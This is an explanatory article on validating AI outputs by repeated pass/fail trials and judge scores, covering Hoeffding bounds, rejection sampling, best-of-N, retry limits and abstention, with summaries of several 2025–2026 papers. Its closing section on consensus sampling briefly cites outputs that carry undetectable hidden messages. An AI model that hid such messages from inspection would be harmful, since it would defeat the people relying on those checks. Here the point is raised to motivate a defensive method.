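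More trials would solve this problem. Once the test rejects nearly all middling programs, A is about 0.2, and limiting their share to 1% with a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,240 trials per program by Hoeffding's formula. But no number of trials works for every program below the threshold, since a program with q = 0.7999 passes about half the time unless K is enormous. If the company wants a guarantee about all programs with q ≤ 0.8, it has to raise the threshold. With τ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, B contains exactly those programs, but the validator will then reject many programs the company would have been happy to use.

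A program with a high pass rate can still fail in use. With q = 0.9, it misreads one invoice in ten and has only a 35% chance of reading ten in a row correctly. The program is as good as the company asked for, so these failures are not false accepts. The accepted programs in the example have an average pass rate of 0.87, so they misread about 13% of new invoices, and most of these mistakes come from the good programs. If a single mistake is costly, the company needs to check each invoice as well as test the program.

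### What a single trial achieves

Hoeffding's inequality is nearly useless when a system runs only one trial per candidate, as many do. With K = 1, every threshold above 0 and up to 1 means accepting the candidate if it passes. The margin can be at most 1, so δ is at least exp(−2), about 0.135, and dividing by A can only increase it. Even this lowest value is far too high, because with η = 1 the set B contains only candidates with q = 0, which never pass. The lower bound on the average pass rate is also weak, since it never exceeds 0.21, even for a generator whose candidates always pass.

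The exact answer is simple, however. With one trial, a candidate passes with probability q, so a(z) = q(z), and A is E[q], the generator's average pass rate. The accepted distribution gives z the probability G(z) q(z)/E[q]. The average pass rate among accepted candidates is therefore

E[q²]/E[q] = E[q] + Var(q)/E[q],

because E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q). The gain depends on how much the candidates' pass rates differ. For the invoice programs, a single trial raises the average from 0.705 to 0.724, compared with 0.87 for the test with 100 trials. Poor programs still make up 43% of those accepted.

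*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a more general version for models that choose a series of actions and then learn to imitate their successful attempts. One trial achieves very little when all candidates pass at similar rates. In Russo's example, a player chooses at random between two slot machines, one that pays out 49.5% of the time and one that pays out 50.5% of the time. Imitating the winning choices raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the improvement available from always choosing the better machine. One trial is enough, however, when chance plays no part in whether a candidate passes. If half of the candidates always pass and the other half never do, one trial separates them perfectly and raises the average pass rate from 0.5 to 1.

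Russo also shows that the relative gain, Var(q)/E[q]², equals the χ² divergence of the accepted distribution from the generator's, a standard measure of how much the two differ. The gain is therefore small when filtering barely changes the distribution, and a developer can estimate it without running new trials by comparing the original model with one that has learned to imitate the successes perfectly.

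Repeating the process makes it more selective. Suppose a generator learned to imitate its accepted outputs perfectly, and the developer then filtered its new outputs with another single trial. After n rounds, the weight of each candidate would be proportional to G(z) q(z)ⁿ. This is the same distribution that a validator would produce by requiring n passes in a row. For the slot machines, the player would need 110 rounds to choose the better one 90% of the time.

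With more than one trial, the gain has a similar form. The average pass rate among accepted candidates is

E[q a]/A = E[q] + Cov(q, a)/A,

where Cov(q, a) is the covariance between a candidate's pass rate and its chance of acceptance. Candidates with higher pass rates are more likely to be accepted, so the covariance can't be negative. Filtering by pass-or-fail trials therefore never lowers the average pass rate, even when the floor from Hoeffding's inequality is too low to show it.

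Graded scores can break this rule. Russo gives an example with 100 options, 99 of which score 0.5 on average, with most of their scores near 0 or 1. The remaining option scores 0.9 on average, and its scores are rarely far from that. A filter that accepts an option if one score exceeds a moderately high threshold favours the best option. But at a threshold of 0.99, the best option passes only about 1.5% of the time, while a typical other option passes about 6%. The filter then favours options with erratic scores, which lowers the average.

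### The training recipe behind the theorem

Lingam and colleagues proved the theorem to justify how they make training data for the guide, the small model that learns to write strategies for a cheap commercial model. The average pass rate of the guide's strategies matters most in their analysis because it is the probability that the cheap model carries out a strategy successfully. If the guide imitated the accepted strategies perfectly, this average would be at least the theorem's floor.

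For the maths problems in GSM8K, a strong model (by default Claude Sonnet 4.5) received a problem and its solution and wrote a strategy. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, then tried to solve the problem using the strategy, and the system compared its answer with the correct one. If the answer was wrong, the strong model revised the strategy, so the draws were not independent. The accepted strategies became training data for the guide, Qwen3-1.7B. The procedure for programming problems was the same, except that Claude 3 Haiku wrote the programs and unit tests judged them.

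The table shows how often the cheap model solved new problems. KodCode and HumanEval are both sets of programming problems, and the guide for both was trained only on KodCode.

| Help for the cheap model | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.89% | 68.69% | 73.17% |
| Strategies from an untrained guide | 73.46% | 72.56% | 79.27% |
| Strategies from a guide trained on accepted strategies | 81.05% | 76.73% | 84.15% |
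| Strategies from the same guide after further reinforcement learning | 93.56% | 84.00% | 91.46% |

On GSM8K, the two models together did no better with an untrained guide than the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which solves 73.39% of the problems alone. Training on accepted strategies raised accuracy by 7.6 points, to well above what either model achieves alone. The 4.2-point gain on KodCode is less certain because it amounts to only about eight of the 200 test problems. The largest improvements on both benchmarks came from reinforcement learning, which the theorem doesn't cover.

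These results don't test the bound. The paper gives no value for K, but it describes checking one generated solution per strategy. With K = 1, the theorem can't limit the share of low-pass-rate strategies to less than 13.5%, whatever the acceptance rate. The gain from filtering would be Var(q)/E[q], but the paper doesn't report how much the pass rates of the strong model's strategies varied. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because none of the training recipes uses the strong model's strategies unfiltered. Some or all of the 7.6 points may therefore come from imitating a much stronger model. Testing the bound would require accepting strategies on the basis of K trials each, running every accepted strategy many more times, and counting how many have true pass rates of τ − η or less.

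## Stricter tests also accept fewer good outputs

The bound δ/A is useful only if the acceptance rate A is much larger than the error term δ = exp(−2Kη²). A developer can make δ as small as they like by choosing a large enough K, but they don't know A in advance. Using more trials or a higher threshold usually lowers A, which weakens the bound and means the developer has to generate more candidates for each release.

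### Estimating the acceptance rate

Lingam and colleagues propose a remedy in an appendix. For a given request, the developer draws M candidates, runs the acceptance test on each, and calls the accepted fraction Â. Each candidate passes with probability A, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to these M results just as it applies to the K trials of one candidate. With probability at least 1 − exp(−2Mε²),

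A ≥ Â − ε.

The developer then chooses K or η so that δ is at most half of Â − ε. If the lower limit Â − ε on A is correct, δ/A is at most 1/2, so at most half of the accepted candidates are in B. The average pass rate of all accepted candidates is then at least (τ − η)/2.

This can take many candidates. For 95% confidence, ε is 0.12 with 100 candidates, 0.039 with 1,000 and 0.012 with 10,000. If the true A is 0.001, 10,000 candidates give a lower limit below zero, and reducing ε to half of A takes about six million. Exact binomial limits are much tighter for such small rates. If 10 out of 10,000 candidates pass, the exact 95% lower limit on A is about 0.00054.

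The confidence level also affects the guarantee. If the developer makes a separate estimate for each request at 95% confidence, about 5% of the lower limits may be too high, and the bound may fail for those requests. The overall share in B could then exceed the computed bound by up to five percentage points. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many candidates for the same ε.

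A applies to only one request, so estimating it makes most sense when the developer wants many outputs for that request, such as a large set of training examples. Testing 1,000 candidates with 10 trials each takes 10,000 trials before the loop releases anything.

### The acceptance rate changes with K

However, this remedy measures the acceptance rate A only for the K used to test the M candidates. If the developer then chooses a larger K, the loop runs a different test, and A changes.

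Suppose 1% of a generator's candidates are good, with q = 0.9, and the other 99% are weak, with q = 0.5. Let τ = 0.8 and η = 0.3, so B contains exactly the weak candidates.

| Trials, K | Good candidates that pass | Weak candidates that pass | A | Bound δ/A | True share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 5.5% | 0.063 | 261% | 85% |
| 20 | 96% | 0.59% | 0.015 | 177% | 38% |
| 30 | 97% | 0.072% | 0.010 | 43% | 6.8% |
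| 50 | 99% | 0.0012% | 0.0099 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The developer starts with K = 10, tests so many candidates that ε is negligible, and finds that A is about 0.063. Half of that is 0.032, and the smallest K for which exp(−2Kη²) is below 0.032 is 20. According to the rule, the bound should be at most 50%. But at K = 20, A is only 0.015, so the bound is 177%, which is uninformative.

The estimate is wrong because 85% of the candidates that pass at K = 10 are weak and pass only by chance. They inflate A, and they are the ones a longer test removes.

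In this example the true share in B is 38%, so the guarantee of "at most half" holds, but only because Hoeffding's inequality overstates how often weak candidates pass (2.7% instead of 0.59%). If only 0.1% of candidates were good, A would be 0.056 at K = 10 and the rule would again select K = 20, but 86% of the accepted candidates would be weak, so the guarantee would be false.

Subtracting ε helps, but not enough. In the original example, with M = 1,000 and a typical estimate of 0.063, the rule gives K = 25, where the bound is still 95%.

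Lingam and colleagues also allow the developer to adjust η instead of K. This is safe because the validator doesn't use η, so A stays the same. But at K = 10 the developer would need a margin of about 0.42. B would then contain only candidates with pass rates of 0.38 or less, so the bound would be correct but wouldn't cover any of the weak candidates.

### Choosing K before estimating A

The simplest fix is to estimate A again at the final K. If the bound is still too high, the developer raises K and repeats the estimate with new candidates. In the example, K goes from 10 to 20, 28 and finally 30, where the bound is 43%. The error probabilities of the four estimates add up, so if each has 99% confidence, all four are correct with probability at least 96%.

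Another repair uses a lower limit on A that doesn't depend on lucky passes:

A ≥ (share of good candidates) × (chance that a good candidate passes).

In the example, a candidate with q = 0.9 passes with probability at least 0.91 whenever K is 20 or more, so A is at least 0.0091 for all such K. The developer can then find K in one step. 30 trials bring the bound below 50%, and 52 bring it below 1%. This requires a lower limit on the share of good candidates, which the developer could get by running a long test on a sample of candidates. That share is a property of the generator, so it doesn't change with K.

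Neither repair helps if every candidate is in B, because the bound never falls below 100%. If every candidate has q = 0.5, more trials raise the bound, from 302% at K = 10 to 1,034% at K = 50, because A falls faster than δ.

### The cost of each release

The loop draws 1/A candidates on average for each one that passes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) also derives this result. Each candidate takes K trials, so a release takes K/A trials on average. In the example, that is about 158 trials at K = 10, 1,300 at K = 20, 2,870 at K = 30 and 5,040 at K = 50.

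Between K = 10 and K = 20, the total number of trials rises eightfold, mostly because the loop stops releasing weak candidates that pass by luck. Between K = 30 and K = 50, the number of draws rises only from 96 to 101, since nearly all accepted candidates are already good. The total number of trials then grows roughly in proportion to K, while the bound falls from 43% to 1.2%, so the extra trials are worthwhile.

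These are averages, and the number of draws varies a lot. When A is small, about one release in twenty takes more than three times the average.

The validator can save trials by stopping as soon as the result is certain. With K = 50 and τ = 0.8, a candidate that has failed 11 times can no longer pass. A weak candidate reaches its eleventh failure after 22 trials on average, so early stopping reduces the expected number of trials from about 5,040 to about 2,240. Early stopping doesn't change which candidates pass, so the bound stays the same.

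A low acceptance rate also moves the released outputs further from what the generator normally produces. Mukherjee and colleagues measure this by the average ratio of an output's probability after filtering to its probability before. If the validator always makes the same decision about the same output, this ratio is 1/A, which is also the expected number of draws. To limit this ratio, they propose a method that sometimes releases an output that failed the test, which reduces accuracy somewhat but keeps the outputs closer to the original generator's.

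### Raising the threshold

In the example with K, longer tests accepted slightly more good candidates, whose pass rate was well above the threshold. Raising the threshold, however, makes more good candidates fail. The invoice test, with 100 trials and the original generator, shows how quickly the share of good programs (q = 0.90) that pass falls as the threshold rises.

| Threshold τ | Good programs that pass | Bad share of accepted programs | Programs written per release |
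|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.9% | 18% | 4.1 |
| 0.85 | 96% | 1.7% | 5.1 |
| 0.90 | 58% | 0.04% | 8.6 |
| 0.95 | 5.8% | 0.0003% | 87 |
| 1.00 | 0.003% | 0.000002% | 188,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 is well worth it. It cuts the share of released programs that are bad by about nine-tenths, and the company has to generate only one more program per release. Requiring a perfect score makes little sense, because the company would discard nearly every good program to remove bad ones that it already almost never accepts.

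In this test, a higher threshold always reduces the bad share of accepted outputs, because an output that passes more times is more likely to have a high true pass rate. Raising the threshold is less dependable with other scores. An AI judge may give its highest scores to wrong answers that look convincing, and a stricter threshold does not remove those.

### ROC curves

A *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, plots a scoring validator's true-accept rate t against its false-accept rate f as the threshold moves, showing the tradeoff between the validator's two types of error. The operating characteristic curve used in factory inspection keeps the threshold fixed.

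Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and an AI judge grades each answer as high, medium or low. Out of 100 answers, the grades are:

| Grade | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 8 |
| Medium | 8 | 16 |
| Low | 2 | 56 |

If the loop accepts everything, both rates are 1, at the top right corner of the curve. If it accepts medium and high grades, it accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, so t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. If it accepts only high grades, t = 0.5 and f = 0.1. Straight lines connect these points and the origin, where the loop accepts nothing. A judge that graded at random would produce the diagonal from the origin to the top right corner.

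Dorner and colleagues write T(f) for the height of the curve at f. For a single question, accuracy is one minus the bad share, with T(f) in place of t:

pT(f) / (pT(f) + (1 − p)f).

The judge matters only through the ratio T(f)/f, as in the odds form. This ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve.

In the example, accuracy is 20% with no filtering, 43% when accepting medium and high grades, and 56% when accepting only high grades. The average number of draws per release is 1, 2.4 and 5.6, respectively. Tightening the filter the first time therefore adds about 17 percentage points of accuracy per extra draw, and tightening it again adds only 4.

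Dorner and colleagues show that these early gains depend on the curve near the top right corner. They are largest when the judge gives its lowest scores only to wrong answers, because the loop can then reject some answers without losing any right ones. In that case, accuracy at first rises by p for each extra draw, or 20 points in the example. If the lowest-scoring answers are right as often as the rest, the first rejections don't improve accuracy.

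### The limit under ever stricter thresholds

The other end of the curve determines what happens when the threshold becomes very strict. Suppose the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, with slope T′(0). For small f, T(f) is then approximately T′(0)f. Substituting this into the formula for accuracy and cancelling f gives the limit that Dorner and colleagues prove:

accuracy → T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p).

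The slope T′(0) measures how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to receive a score at the very top. In the example it is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the limit is 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%. No stricter threshold exists, since high is the best grade. Accepting only half of the high-graded answers at random would require twice as many draws for the same accuracy.

The limit is below 100% whenever T′(0) is finite. T′(0) is finite if the judge scores some wrong answers, such as those that follow consistently from one early mistake, as highly as the best right ones.

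If some threshold accepts some right answers and no wrong ones, the curve starts above the origin, at height T(0). Accuracy then reaches 100% with a finite number of draws per release, 1/(pT(0)) on average.

Dorner and colleagues suggest that the quality of the validator may limit reinforcement learning in the same way as it limits rejection sampling. They consider training that rewards a model for each accepted output and penalises it for moving away from the original generator. In the ideal solution, the probability of an accepted output grows by a factor of exp(1/β) relative to that of a rejected one, where β is the strength of the penalty. As β approaches zero, the rejected outputs disappear and the accepted ones keep their relative frequencies, so the trained model approaches the accepted distribution, with the same share of bad outputs. Real training may not reach the ideal solution,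 so the link to reinforcement learning is only a suggestion.

### Mild thresholds do not predict strict ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that a developer can't reliably extrapolate from accuracy gains at a few mild thresholds to the limit that accuracy approaches as the threshold gets stricter. Testing every threshold up to some average number of draws reveals the curve only down to a certain false-accept rate. The limit depends on the part of the curve below that rate, which the known part hardly restricts.

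Suppose the judge in the example actually gives scores from 0 to 100, and the developer has tested thresholds only up to the lowest score that counts as high. The developer knows that the high group contains 10 right and 8 wrong answers out of every 100 drawn, but not how they rank within the group. There are several possibilities:

- All 8 wrong answers score above all 10 right ones. As the threshold rises, accuracy falls from 56% to zero.
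- Right and wrong answers are evenly mixed at every score. Accuracy stays at 56%, however many answers the loop rejects.
- The top 6 answers are all right, and the other 4 right answers are mixed with the 8 wrong ones. Accuracy reaches 100%, at about 17 draws per release.

The general proof uses the same idea. To get a limit of zero, it sets the unknown part of the curve to zero. To get a limit of 100%, it continues the curve horizontally to the vertical axis, so that the strictest thresholds accept right answers and no wrong ones. Both curves are possible because the only requirement for an ROC curve is that it never falls as f increases.

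We can also reasonably assume that the curve is *concave*, meaning that it never gets steeper as f increases. This holds when a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be right. If the curve is concave, a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy, which rules out the first possibility in the list.

Concavity doesn't rule out the other two possibilities. In the proof, a straight line from the last known point to the origin gives the lowest possible limit, because accuracy stays constant along it. Extending the curve at its last known slope gives the highest. If accuracy was still rising at the last tested threshold, this extension meets the vertical axis above the origin, where accuracy is 100%. In the third possibility, the lower part of the high group has 4 right and 8 wrong answers, the same ratio as in the medium group, so the curve is concave. The developer therefore learns only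 that the limit is between 56% and 100%.

To find out more, the developer has to check answers with very high scores. This takes many draws if such scores are rare, and someone must be able to tell which answers are right.

### Comparison with picking the best of N

Best-of-N sampling is easier to run than rejection sampling, because the developer knows in advance how many answers to generate and can generate them all in parallel. But Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate when it uses the same number of draws on average.

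If the judge is perfect and 20% of answers are right, rejection sampling needs five draws on average and always releases a right answer. Best-of-5 also uses five draws, but it releases a right answer only if at least one of them is right, which happens 67% of the time. Rejection sampling does better with the same average number of draws because it stops at the first right answer and continues past five draws when the first five are all wrong.

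With the imperfect judge from the example, the results are:

| Method | Average number of draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, medium or high grade | 2.4 | 43% |
| Best-of-3 | 3 | 37% |
| Rejection sampling, high grade only | 5.6 | 56% |
| Best-of-6 | 6 | 48% |
| Best-of-20 | 20 | 55% |

The proof compares how often each method releases a wrong answer. In best-of-N, an answer wins if it beats the best of the other N − 1, so its competitors in effect set a random threshold. A fresh answer fails this threshold with average probability (N − 1)/N. Rejection sampling that averages N draws uses a fixed threshold with the same failure probability. If the curve is concave, the random threshold is on average at least as likely as the fixed one to let a wrong answer through, because thresholds milder than the fixed one add at least as many errors as stricter ones remove.

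As N grows, best-of-N selects outputs with ever higher scores, so its accuracy approaches the same limit as that of rejection sampling, which is 56% in the example. Increasing N never lowers best-of-N's accuracy if the curve is concave, but it can otherwise, because more draws make a convincing wrong answer more likely to win.

Extrapolating from small N also fails. Dorner and colleagues prove this by changing the curve only where f is below some tiny value d, which changes best-of-N accuracy by at most about N(1 − p)d. For p = 0.2, N = 10 and d = 0.001, that is 0.8 percentage points. Two judges could therefore give nearly the same accuracy for every N up to 10, yet one could approach 0% and the other 100% as N grows. If the curve is concave, accuracy again cannot fall to zero, but it can still rise to 100%.

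### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500

In work presented at ICLR in 2026, Dorner and colleagues tested their predictions with Qwen3 and Llama models. The generator's prompt included five solved examples before each question. The judge reasoned through each answer step by step and scored it from 0 to 10. A single score is coarse, so in most runs they averaged five scores for each answer.

They used the 1,000 scored answers mentioned earlier to simulate both methods on individual GSM8K questions. They chose questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered incorrectly, so that filtering could improve the result. On one question, several judges produced the same early gains when used to filter Qwen3-1.7B's answers. With best-of-N, accuracy was almost identical across these judges up to N = 3 and then diverged, so a developer comparing them on three draws would have had no reason to prefer one.

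On another question, Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers, and either the same model or the larger Llama-4-17B-16E judged them. With both judges, rejection sampling beat best-of-N for the same number of draws. The smaller judge's curve wasn't concave everywhere, so rejection sampling can still have an advantage when the proof's concavity assumption doesn't fully hold. Even the predictions with the largest relative error were within one percentage point of the simulated results.

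Dorner and colleagues then ran both methods on every test question in GSM8K and MATH-500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as judges. They stopped rejection sampling after 25 answers and counted the question as wrong if none had passed. On both datasets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of answers, but the difference disappeared as that number grew. On GSM8K, accuracy was the same with either judge when there were few answers, but clearly differed when there were more.

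These results go beyond the theorems, which apply to one question at a time. Across a dataset, a fixed threshold uses more draws on questions where few answers pass, while best-of-N uses the same number on every question. The theorems don't establish which method is better on average. Rejection sampling did better in the full-dataset comparison, but that comparison covers only one small generator and two judges from the same family.

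The experiments also show that a real judge's threshold can soon reach its maximum. Even when rejection sampling required a perfect score, it often stopped after a few answers, because the judges gave many answers perfect scores. To simulate larger numbers of draws on single questions, Dorner and colleagues had to reject some perfect-scoring answers at random, which adds draws without improving accuracy.

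## Retries, limits on retries and abstention

The bound δ/A applies to a loop that runs until a candidate passes. If the loop instead abstains after R failed attempts, its developer can ask what share of the released outputs is bad, or how likely a request is to end in a bad release. If most requests end in abstention, the second number is much smaller than the first.

### Risk per release and risk per request

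The loop reaches attempt i with probability (1 − A)^(i−1), and that attempt releases a bad output with probability (1 − p)f. Adding up over R attempts gives

P(the request ends in a bad release) = (1 − p)f × [1 + (1 − A) + … + (1 − A)^(R−1)] = bad share × [1 − (1 − A)^R],

because the sum in the first brackets equals [1 − (1 − A)^R]/A, and (1 − p)f/A is the bad share. The factor 1 − (1 − A)^R is the probability that the loop releases anything. Dividing by it gives back the bad share, whatever R is. For one fixed request, a limit on attempts therefore doesn't improve the released outputs. It only replaces some releases with abstentions, and it removes good and bad ones in the same proportion.

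For the invoice programs, with the original generator and a threshold of 0.8, the results are:

| Limit on attempts, R | No program | Good program | Bad program | Bad share of released programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 20% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 3 | 43% | 46% | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 6% | 77% | 17% | 18% |
| None | 0% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

The last column is the relevant one for someone who has just received a program. The probability per request matters more to a developer who wants to limit total harm and loses little when the system abstains.

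### A bound that does not need the acceptance rate

The same sum gives a simple bound for low-pass-rate candidates. On any attempt, the candidate is in B with probability G(B), and it then passes with probability at most δ. The loop reaches each attempt with probability at most 1, so

P(the request ends in the release of an output in B) ≤ R × G(B) × δ.

The bound doesn't depend on the acceptance rate A, so the developer doesn't need to estimate it. If G(B) is also unknown, replacing it with 1 gives a bound of Rδ, which is 0.34% for any generator when K = 100, η = 0.2 and R = 10.

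Suppose only one candidate in a thousand passes this test. The earlier theorem then limits the share of released outputs in B to 34%, a hundred times the 0.34% limit per request. Both limits are correct, because a loop with ten attempts releases an output for only about 1% of requests, and 34% of 1% is 0.34%. A low limit per request therefore does not guarantee that a released output is unlikely to be in B.

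To keep the risk per request below b, the developer needs

K = ln(R/b) / (2η²)

trials per candidate. For b = 1% and η = 0.2, that is 87 trials if R = 10, 116 if R = 100 and 144 if R = 1,000. The calculation avoids the problem that A changes with K, since A plays no part in it. It also works for a mixture of requests. The bound is proportional to G(B), so the developer can use the average of G(B) over all requests, whereas averaging A makes the bound δ/A too low.

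The bound Rδ holds even when the generator uses its failures to change later proposals, as when Lingam and colleagues' strong model revises a rejected strategy. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a sequence of proposals, each of which may depend on the outcomes of earlier ones. The proof conditions on everything that happened before a given attempt. If the trials for that attempt are new, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, and a bad proposal passes with at most the permitted error probability. This holds for every possible history, so we can add the error probabilities of all the attempts by the union bound.

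The theorem allows each attempt to have its own error probability, so a loop can retry without limit. If attempt i has an error probability of 1%/(i(i + 1)), the probabilities add up to at most 1% over any number of attempts. With η = 0.2, the first attempt then needs 67 trials, the tenth 117 and the hundredth 173. If every candidate is in B, this loop has at least a 99% chance of running forever, whereas a loop with a fixed test will eventually release one of them if they have any chance of passing.

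### Tasks with many steps

A long task may run the loop once for each step, and an error in any step can ruin the result. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive the bad share for a single step and show that, if the error rates are the same at every step, a chain of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − bad share)^n. With a bad share of 1%, a chain of 16 steps fails 15% of the time.

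Abstentions accumulate across steps too. If half of the candidates pass and the loop allows five attempts, a single step returns nothing 3% of the time, but 40% of 16-step chains fail to finish because some step returns nothing.

A system can check a segment of several steps at once, instead of checking every step, and redo the whole segment if it fails. Longer segments need fewer checks but waste more work when they fail. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with large numbers, where the model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains ended correctly. With a check after every four steps, 99 of 100 did, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16. The checks were unusually easy because ordinary software combined the four calculations into one formula beforehand, and that work wasn't included in the 25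 calls.

### Easy and hard requests

A limit on attempts leaves the bad share unchanged only when all requests are equally difficult. The two-difficulty model from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* illustrates the case where difficulty varies. As before, 58% of requests are easy, and the generator is right on 87% of draws for those and 13% for the rest. The validator accepts a quarter of the wrong outputs.

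On an easy request, a candidate passes with probability 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.25 = 0.9025. On a hard one, the probability is 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25 = 0.3475. Applying the formula for R attempts to each group and weighting by 58% and 42% gives:

| Limit on attempts, R | No release | Good release | Bad release | Bad share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 64.4% | 17.2% | 21.0% |
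| 3 | 11.7% | 67.2% | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 69.8% | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| None | 0% | 71.6% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

Allowing more attempts changes the mix of easy and hard requests among the releases, but the bad share stays at 3.6% for easy requests and 63% for hard ones. With one attempt, most hard requests end in abstention, so they account for only 22% of releases. With unlimited attempts they account for 42%, because each hard request is retried until an output passes. Going from one attempt to unlimited attempts adds 15.7 good releases and 17.4 bad ones per hundred requests.

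A rejection is therefore evidence that the request is hard. Before the first attempt, the probability that a request is hard is 42%. Stroebl and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to update this to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. The probability that a passing output is bad is 16.5% on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. In a mixture of requests, an output released after more rejections is more likely to be bad, although the number of rejections makes no difference for a single request of known difficulty.

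### When wrong releases have a cost

Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad release does. Suppose a good release is worth 1, a bad one −c, and an abstention 0. Each attempt at a request then has an expected value of pt − c(1 − p)f, which has the same sign on every attempt at a fixed request. Ignoring computation, it is therefore best to retry without limit if the bad share is below 1/(1 + c) and to make no attempts if it is above. A limit of, say, three attempts can be best only because the system applies the same limit to easy and hard requests.

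In the two-difficulty model, the second attempt is 1.38 times as likely to produce a good release as a bad one, and the third only 0.72 times as likely. The system should therefore stop after two attempts if c = 1 and after one if c = 4. If c = 10, it shouldn't try at all, because even the first attempt is only about five times as likely to produce a good release as a bad one. If c is below about 0.6, more attempts always help, because each attempt has a positive expected value even on a hard request.

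The paper's formula for the value of attempt k appears to contain a small error. It calculates the chance of reaching that attempt from the updated probabilities of easy and hard requests, when it should use the initial ones. This changes the size of each attempt's value but not its sign, so the best number of attempts stays the same.

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect on HumanEval's programming exercises. They generated 200 programs per exercise with each of several models. A simulated system went through an exercise's programs in random order and released the first one that passed the original tests, if it found one within the limit. It earned 1 if the program also passed the extended tests and lost c if not, for c = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. They repeated this with 1,000 random orders and averaged the reward for each limit up to 200.

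With c = 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. When c was high enough, the best limit was sometimes zero. As in the simple model, the best limits were low because most exercises were either very easy or very hard for a given model. For GPT-4o, extra attempts made little difference.

The best limit varied a lot between models. The bad share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limit for those models was much higher, especially when c was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They note that they studied only programming, that other prompts might change the results, and that the models may have seen the original tests in training. They don't estimate c for any real application, and choosing the right limit for a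 particular product requires that estimate.

### Telling hard requests apart

Applying the same retry limit to every request is a crude way of giving up on hard ones. In the two-difficulty model with c = 4, the best such limit earns an average of 0.12 per request. A system that could recognise hard requests in advance would earn 0.48 by refusing them and retrying the easy ones without limit.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that attempt k + 1 is the first to solve it is p(1 − p)^k, which is highest for problems of intermediate difficulty. It makes sense to make few attempts at problems that are almost hopeless, but recognising them is difficult.

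Bae tested this on stored answers to MATH problems by a very weak model, Pythia-1.4B. Trying every unsolved problem in turn, with an average of 16 attempts each, solved 14% of them. Using a related model's past results to choose which problems to try raised this to 27%. Strong language models' estimates of difficulty, based on the text of the problems, were a poor guide to where the weak Pythia models failed, and using them gained at most 1.7 percentage points.

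These results assume that the validator makes no mistakes. When Bae simulated a false-accept rate of 2%, the gain fell by about 40%, and at 5% it almost disappeared. A false accept removes the problem from the pool with a wrong answer. At 5%, a problem that the model can never solve has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of being removed this way within 16 attempts. By then, the system has few unsolved problems left to choose between.

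### Few attempts and many attempts

Iyengar's formula for the probability of a good release, (pt/A) × [1 − (1 − A)^R], never decreases as R grows, even for a mixture of requests. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues because Iyengar counts bad releases and abstentions equally as failures, so more attempts can't lower the score.

Iyengar proves that with few attempts, an imperfect validator does almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong output. If both validators check the same candidates and make the same decisions on the correct ones, the two loops release the same output unless the imperfect validator accepts a wrong candidate within R attempts. By the same sum as before, this happens with probability at most R(1 − p)f, so the two success rates differ by at most that amount.

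In the earlier example with p = 5% and f = 1%, false accepts lower the success rate by only 1.6 percentage points with ten attempts, but by nearly 16 with a hundred, when the loop has reached its accuracy ceiling. A trial run with a few attempts per request therefore gives little indication of how much false accepts will lower the success rate when many more are allowed.

False rejections matter more when there are few attempts. Iyengar used an AI judge to filter proposed fixes for real software problems from SWE-Bench Verified. With one attempt per problem, the filter lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and the system couldn't try again. Iyengar's proposed method for choosing thresholds used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more. This choice, too, depends on counting an abstention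 as no better than a wrong fix.

Iyengar also tested reassigning the attempts saved when a candidate passes early to problems that were still unresolved. On the programming problems in CodeContests, this raised the share solved by 0.56 percentage points on average. The public tests there rarely accept wrong programs. With weaker tests, the same policy would send extra attempts to the requests on which a passing output is most likely to be wrong.

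### Consensus sampling

A limit on attempts can also be the basis of a safety guarantee. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider outputs with defects that no inspection can find, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Their method compares how likely several models are to produce the output instead of inspecting it.

A developer has k models, believes that at least s of them are safe, and doesn't know which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output y from it. It then calculates the probability that each of the k models would produce y, and accepts y with probability

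(average of the s smallest of these probabilities) / (average of all k).

If no output passes within R rounds, the algorithm abstains.

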